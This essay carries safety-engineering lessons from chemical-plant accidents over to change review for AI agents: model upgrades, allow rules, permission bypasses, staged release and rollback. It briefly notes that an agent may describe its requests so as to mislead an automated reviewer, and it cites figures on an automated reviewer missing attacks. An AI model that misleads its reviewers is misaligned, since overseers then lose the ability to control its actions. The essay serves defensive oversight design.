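Occidental designed Piper Alpha to produce and export oil. When it asked to increase production, it got permission on condition that it export the gas it had been burning off. Macleod and Richardson describe how the company added a gas treatment plant in several phases and began exporting gas in December 1978. The new equipment stood beside the control room and under the electrical plant, the radio room and the accommodation.

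The platform's original safety design assumed that fire was the worst case. Pressurized gas added the risk of an explosion, but the designers did not effectively revisit that assumption. Ten years later, the first explosion wrecked the control room and disabled the radio room almost immediately. *Gas Condensate Reinjection Pump Leak* (Marsh, 2023) lists inadequate management of change among the root causes, along with the permit failures.

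The permits help explain why condensate leaked, and the retrofit helps explain why a small leak could disable the platform's command. The gas plant worked for a decade, so reviewers who checked only whether it worked would have approved it. They needed to check which earlier safety decisions the new equipment had made out of date.

### How often do such reviews fail?

Estimates of how many accidents involve a badly managed change range from less than 1% to 80%. Piong, Chin and colleagues (2017), in *The Contribution of Management of Change to Process Safety Accident*, studied 630 accidents from 1990 to 2015 and attributed 149 of their 1,633 causes, or 9.1%, to poor management of change. Most accidents had several causes, so up to 24% of the accidents could have been affected, if each of the 149 causes came from a different accident. They also cite a study that traced 80% of large accidents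 to failures in managing change. Laughland (2018), in *Practical experience with Management of Change*, searched the European Union's database of major accidents and found that only 4 of 891 reports explicitly identified the problem. Laughland finds this hard to believe and blames the poor quality of the reports.

The figures vary so much partly because almost every accident follows some kind of change, so the count depends on whether the investigator looks for one. It also depends on how investigators label causes. Wang, Henriksen and colleagues (2021), in *Factors contributing to US chemical plant process safety incidents*, examined 79 incidents and found that the three most common factors were design, preventive maintenance and safeguards. However, a poor design may have been a modification that nobody reviewed.

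Inspections provide more information about the reviews themselves. After an explosion at a Texas City refinery in 2005, OSHA inspected refineries across the United States for four years. Laughland reports that 92 of its citations, about 9%, concerned management of change, and that 39 of these were for failing to establish or implement a system at all. Nobody had used the management-of-change procedure in any of the four European accidents either. In one of them, ethylene escaped after a plant fitted a strainer instead of a filter.

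#### Changes that nobody recognizes

Audits by Laughland's firm repeatedly found that companies had no clear definition of a change. In *Common Failures in Management of Change*, Clarke (2019), who visited plants for insurers for nearly 25 years, describes a site that replaced a pump with one of a different type and saw no need for a review. Purchasing departments far from the refinery often approve a switch to a different crude oil, which can corrode the pipes, without asking the plant's engineers.

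Changes to the organization are the easiest to miss. Only 8 of the 149 failures that Piong and colleagues counted were organizational, but few investigators may have looked for them. Before a 1998 explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia, the company had moved its engineers to a head office about 200 km away, and the official investigation concluded that their absence contributed to the accident. *Investigations with findings related to modernization of process safety management* records that the U.S. Chemical Safety Board recommended reviews of organizational changes after Texas City. Companies often leave such changes to the personnel department, which may not know what an engineer on site helps protect.

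#### Temporary changes and late reviews

Clarke often finds "temporary" hoses that staff installed months earlier. A typical limit for a temporary change is 30 days, and Clarke would treat anything still in place after three months as permanent. A deadly example was Piper Alpha, where staff left the fire pumps on manual most of the time.

Urgent repairs accounted for 46 of the 149 failures, about three times as many as temporary changes. Piong and colleagues found that staff in a hurry to restart simplified the risk assessment or skipped the review. Some plants therefore allow an emergency change after a shorter review and complete the full one later, usually within 24 hours. This works only if somebody competent is on duty to make the first decision. Clarke warns that the night shift may avoid the procedure if it needs the signature of a plant manager who is away for the weekend.

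Too much review can also cause changes to go unreviewed. Clarke has seen companies require a HAZOP, a detailed team study of everything that could deviate from the design, for every change. This created a huge backlog, and staff began making small changes without any scrutiny.

### Which changes to an agent count?

An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions, its tools, the rules that govern them and the systems it acts on. A change to any of these can invalidate an earlier authorization decision, each in a different way.

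| Change | What may no longer hold | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Test results from the old version | Run both versions on the same cases and compare them one by one |
| Edited instructions | How the agent interprets requests | A second person reads the edit, and the tests run again |
| Added tool | The belief that the agent's combined access is harmless | List what the new tool makes possible together with the old ones |
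| Wider allow rule | Which actions a person or reviewer will see | Apply the rule to last month's tool calls and read the ones it would newly allow |
| New data source | Trust in what the agent reads | Test with hostile text, and decide where the data may go |
| Changed target system | Permit templates, backups and the map of related resources | The system's owner updates them and tests the isolation again |
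| Departure of an approver or owner | The knowledge behind earlier approvals | A named successor accepts the open permits and rules |

The row for data sources is the closest match to Flixborough's cooling water. Suppose a support agent reads only a company's own manuals, and then somebody connects it to customer emails. The model, tools and permissions stay the same, but strangers can now write text that the agent will read. An engineer who counts only new software as a change would see no need for a review.

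Suppliers make some changes themselves, as when Anthropic made auto mode the default. Anyone who had pinned a different setting kept it. Enterprise customers also stayed on the old setting at first, which Anthropic said would give their administrators time to review the change. Such a delay is good practice, but it helps only customers who carry out the review.

### Can a new model be a replacement in kind?

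A new version of a model usually accepts the same requests as the old one, and a company can often switch by editing a single line. Exempting the switch as a replacement in kind would save a great deal of testing, but that exemption depends on a design specification. An engineer can specify a valve by its size, material and pressure rating, and two valves that meet the specification will behave alike in the conditions it covers. Nobody can write an equivalent specification for how a language model should respond to every possible text, and a set of tests only samples its behaviour.

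A defender of the exemption could reply that the specification need only cover what safety depends on. If a gateway checks every permit and the agent can't reach the production credentials by any other route, then to protect the database, the specification need only require tool calls in the right format, and any model that produces them meets it. This is a good argument for strong isolation, which lets a company change models with less risk. At Microsoft, for example, no agent can write to a core network device, whichever model it uses.

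However, the argument covers only the barrier. Microsoft's agents still choose which playbook to request, and a new model might choose a different one for the same fault. Malik and colleagues themselves list model updates as one reason an agent may act differently on identical inputs. A company also relies on the model's judgement when it lets an agent edit files freely or draft the request an approver will read.

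The exemption can therefore apply when a company moves the same model, with the same settings, to another server. It should not apply to a new version of the model wherever the company relies on the model to choose well. Even a version with a better average score can fail where the old one succeeded.

A stronger automated reviewer can still miss attacks that the old version caught. In Apollo Research's test of Anthropic's reviewer, the strengthened version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Suppose the old version missed 120 of 1,000 attacks. The new one would catch 60 of these and miss about 18 of the other 880. Total misses would fall to 78, but nearly a quarter of them would be attacks the old version caught. Testers should therefore compare versions case by case. Anthropic mainly gave the reviewer more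 information, so the example does not measure how often switching to a new model causes such losses.

### Allow rules that nobody reviews

Permissions can also widen without any new model or tool. In June 2026, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had an allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python that were nearly equivalent to allowing any command. A quarter of interactive sessions bypassed permission checks from the start.

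At that pace, one more person on a team of 20 would start writing allow rules every five weeks, and the share of users who write them would reach three-quarters by the end of the year. The share may not keep growing so steadily, but it is clearly rising. Each rule probably seemed reasonable to the person who wrote it, since it removed a prompt they were tired of answering. A user who adds an allow rule in the middle of a task settles only one of the five matters in OSHA's rule, the authorization. Nobody has to record why the allow rule is needed, what else it permits or when it should end.

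The figures don't show how much harm followed, how many of the rules a company's security staff had examined, or how many users later deleted theirs. Some of these users may work in a sandbox, where a broad rule matters little. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules only while it is on. A user could return to manual approval before a risky job, expecting to see every command, and find that a forgotten rule still approves most of them.

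Clarke's advice on bypassing safety equipment applies to both the rules and the bypassed sessions. Each bypass should have a start date, an end date and a compensating precaution, such as a ban on welding while a fire pump is out of service. For a coding agent, the precaution could be a disposable copy of the project with no production credentials. A company should also review all its active bypasses together, because two that are safe separately may together remove every layer of protection.

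### A review procedure

Review has to start with noticing changes, which plants often fail to do. Software can help more with this for an agent than it can in a refinery. The gateway that checks an agent's permits can keep a digest of the agent's approved configuration, which consists of the exact model version, the instructions, the list of tools and the rules. If the current configuration produces a different digest, the gateway blocks consequential actions until somebody has reviewed the difference. The digest won't change if a supplier alters a tool without renaming it, or if an approver leaves the company. To catch those changes, the company needs notices from suppliers, regular repeat tests and a reminder in the procedure for departing staff.

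Correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's instructions needs a quick look from a colleague and an automatic test run. A change that lets the agent reach new data, take an irreversible action or avoid an existing check needs approval from the owner of whatever it could harm. In an emergency, staff can usually remove access first and review the decision afterwards, but they should not widen access without prior review. Even removing access needs a quick check that it won't disable a safeguard, such as the agent's log.

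Suppose a company wants a new model for the agent that cleans up its customer database. Testers run the old and new versions on the same tasks, including requests the agent should refuse and cases from past incidents. They repeat each task several times, because a model's output varies, and examine every case where the new version did worse. They also test the whole system, because a model that looks safe alone may describe its requests in a way that misleads the automated reviewer.

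Testing has a limit that simple arithmetic makes clear. If a serious fault occurs in a share *p* of tasks, the chance that *n* independent tasks all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, testers need roughly:

*n* = 3 ÷ *p*

After the tests, the company can release the new version in stages, first giving it a small share of the real work. The table assumes 100 tasks a day in the first stage.

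| How often the fault occurs | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Time at 100 tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 8 years |

Staged release finds common faults quickly but is almost useless against very rare ones, and it finds a fault only if somebody recognizes it. The first stage should consist of work the company can undo. Permits and isolation must protect against the faults that the tests and the first stage miss.

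An agent's old permissions should expire when a new version takes over. An approver who let the previous version delete test files without asking was relying on its track record, which the new version does not have. Unused permits lapse, and the owner renews only the standing rules the agent still needs. A suspended permit keeps its reservation until somebody has inspected the half-finished job and issued a new permit.

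To be able to roll back, the company has to keep the old model, instructions, tools and rules together as a set, because the old model may behave badly with instructions rewritten for the new one. It should test the rollback before the release and find out how long the supplier will keep the old model available. Because a rollback restores only the software, staff also need a list of the new version's actions so they can repair any damage.

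The change stays open until a named person confirms that the tests passed, the documents are up to date and the temporary access is gone. Mundy recommends that managers track how many temporary changes have passed their due date. For agents, the software could end temporary changes on that date.

### Does formal approval make changes safer?

Research on ordinary software gives reason to doubt the value of this review. For *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019*, DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, asked people who develop and run software whether significant changes needed approval from an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager. Respondents whose organizations had such a process were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower *change failure rate*, the share of changes that degrade a service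 and need repair.

DORA hypothesized that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier and harder to fix, and its data supported this. If the same holds for agents, a company that responds to each incident by requiring another approval could make further incidents more likely.

The almost 1,000 respondents reported on their own organizations and were not a random sample, since DORA recruited them through mailing lists, social media and its own contacts. DORA made some adjustments for industry, company size and experience, but it surveyed people only once, so the results cannot show whether the approvals or the failures came first. DORA notes that organizations often add approvals after problems with their releases, which would produce the same correlation even if the approvals did some good.

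The measures also leave out much of what matters for consequential actions. The "low performer" label depends partly on speed, and any approval step takes time. The failure rate counts a brief slowdown and a lost database each as one failed change. A board that let through the usual number of small faults but prevented one disaster in ten years would appear useless in this survey.

DORA's *Streamlining change approval* advises that a colleague on the same team approve each change before it enters the shared code, while automated tests check for faults. Changes that an analysis flags as high-risk get extra scrutiny. The 2019 report adds that automatic limits can block some changes even after a colleague has approved them, for example if they would raise computing costs above a threshold. The advisory board then coordinates teams and improves the process instead of judging individual changes.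 Respondents who clearly understood how to get a change approved were 1.8 times as likely to be in the best-performing group, so a company can benefit just by explaining its procedure.

Much of this carries over to agents. Teams edit instructions and rules often, in small steps that a colleague can read, and a distant committee would probably understand them less well. Microsoft's experience is consistent with this. After each tool's team took over its own access rules, with a required reviewer for every change, conflicts between rules fell from 8.2 to 1.4 a month, and changes took less time. This was a before-and-after comparison at one company, and fewer conflicts do not necessarily mean fewer harmful actions.

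Peer review works less well for a new model. The reviewer sees only a changed version number, which doesn't show how the agent's behaviour will differ. The reviewer therefore has to judge test results, which are less conclusive than for ordinary software because the same request can produce different actions. A team can split a big software release into small pieces but has to adopt a new model all at once, so DORA's reasoning about large batches suggests more caution with upgrades than with everyday edits.

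A team should ask a database's owner before giving an agent the power to delete from it. DORA's finding is a strong argument against sending every change to a board, and Clarke reached much the same conclusion from chemical plants that required a full study for every change. The finding counts only weakly against asking the owner, who is outside the team that runs the agent but knows the system at risk. DORA says distant boards often lack that knowledge. The owner should also decide on any change that weakens the checks protecting the database, because a team that finds a check inconvenient is badly placed to judge whether it is still needed.
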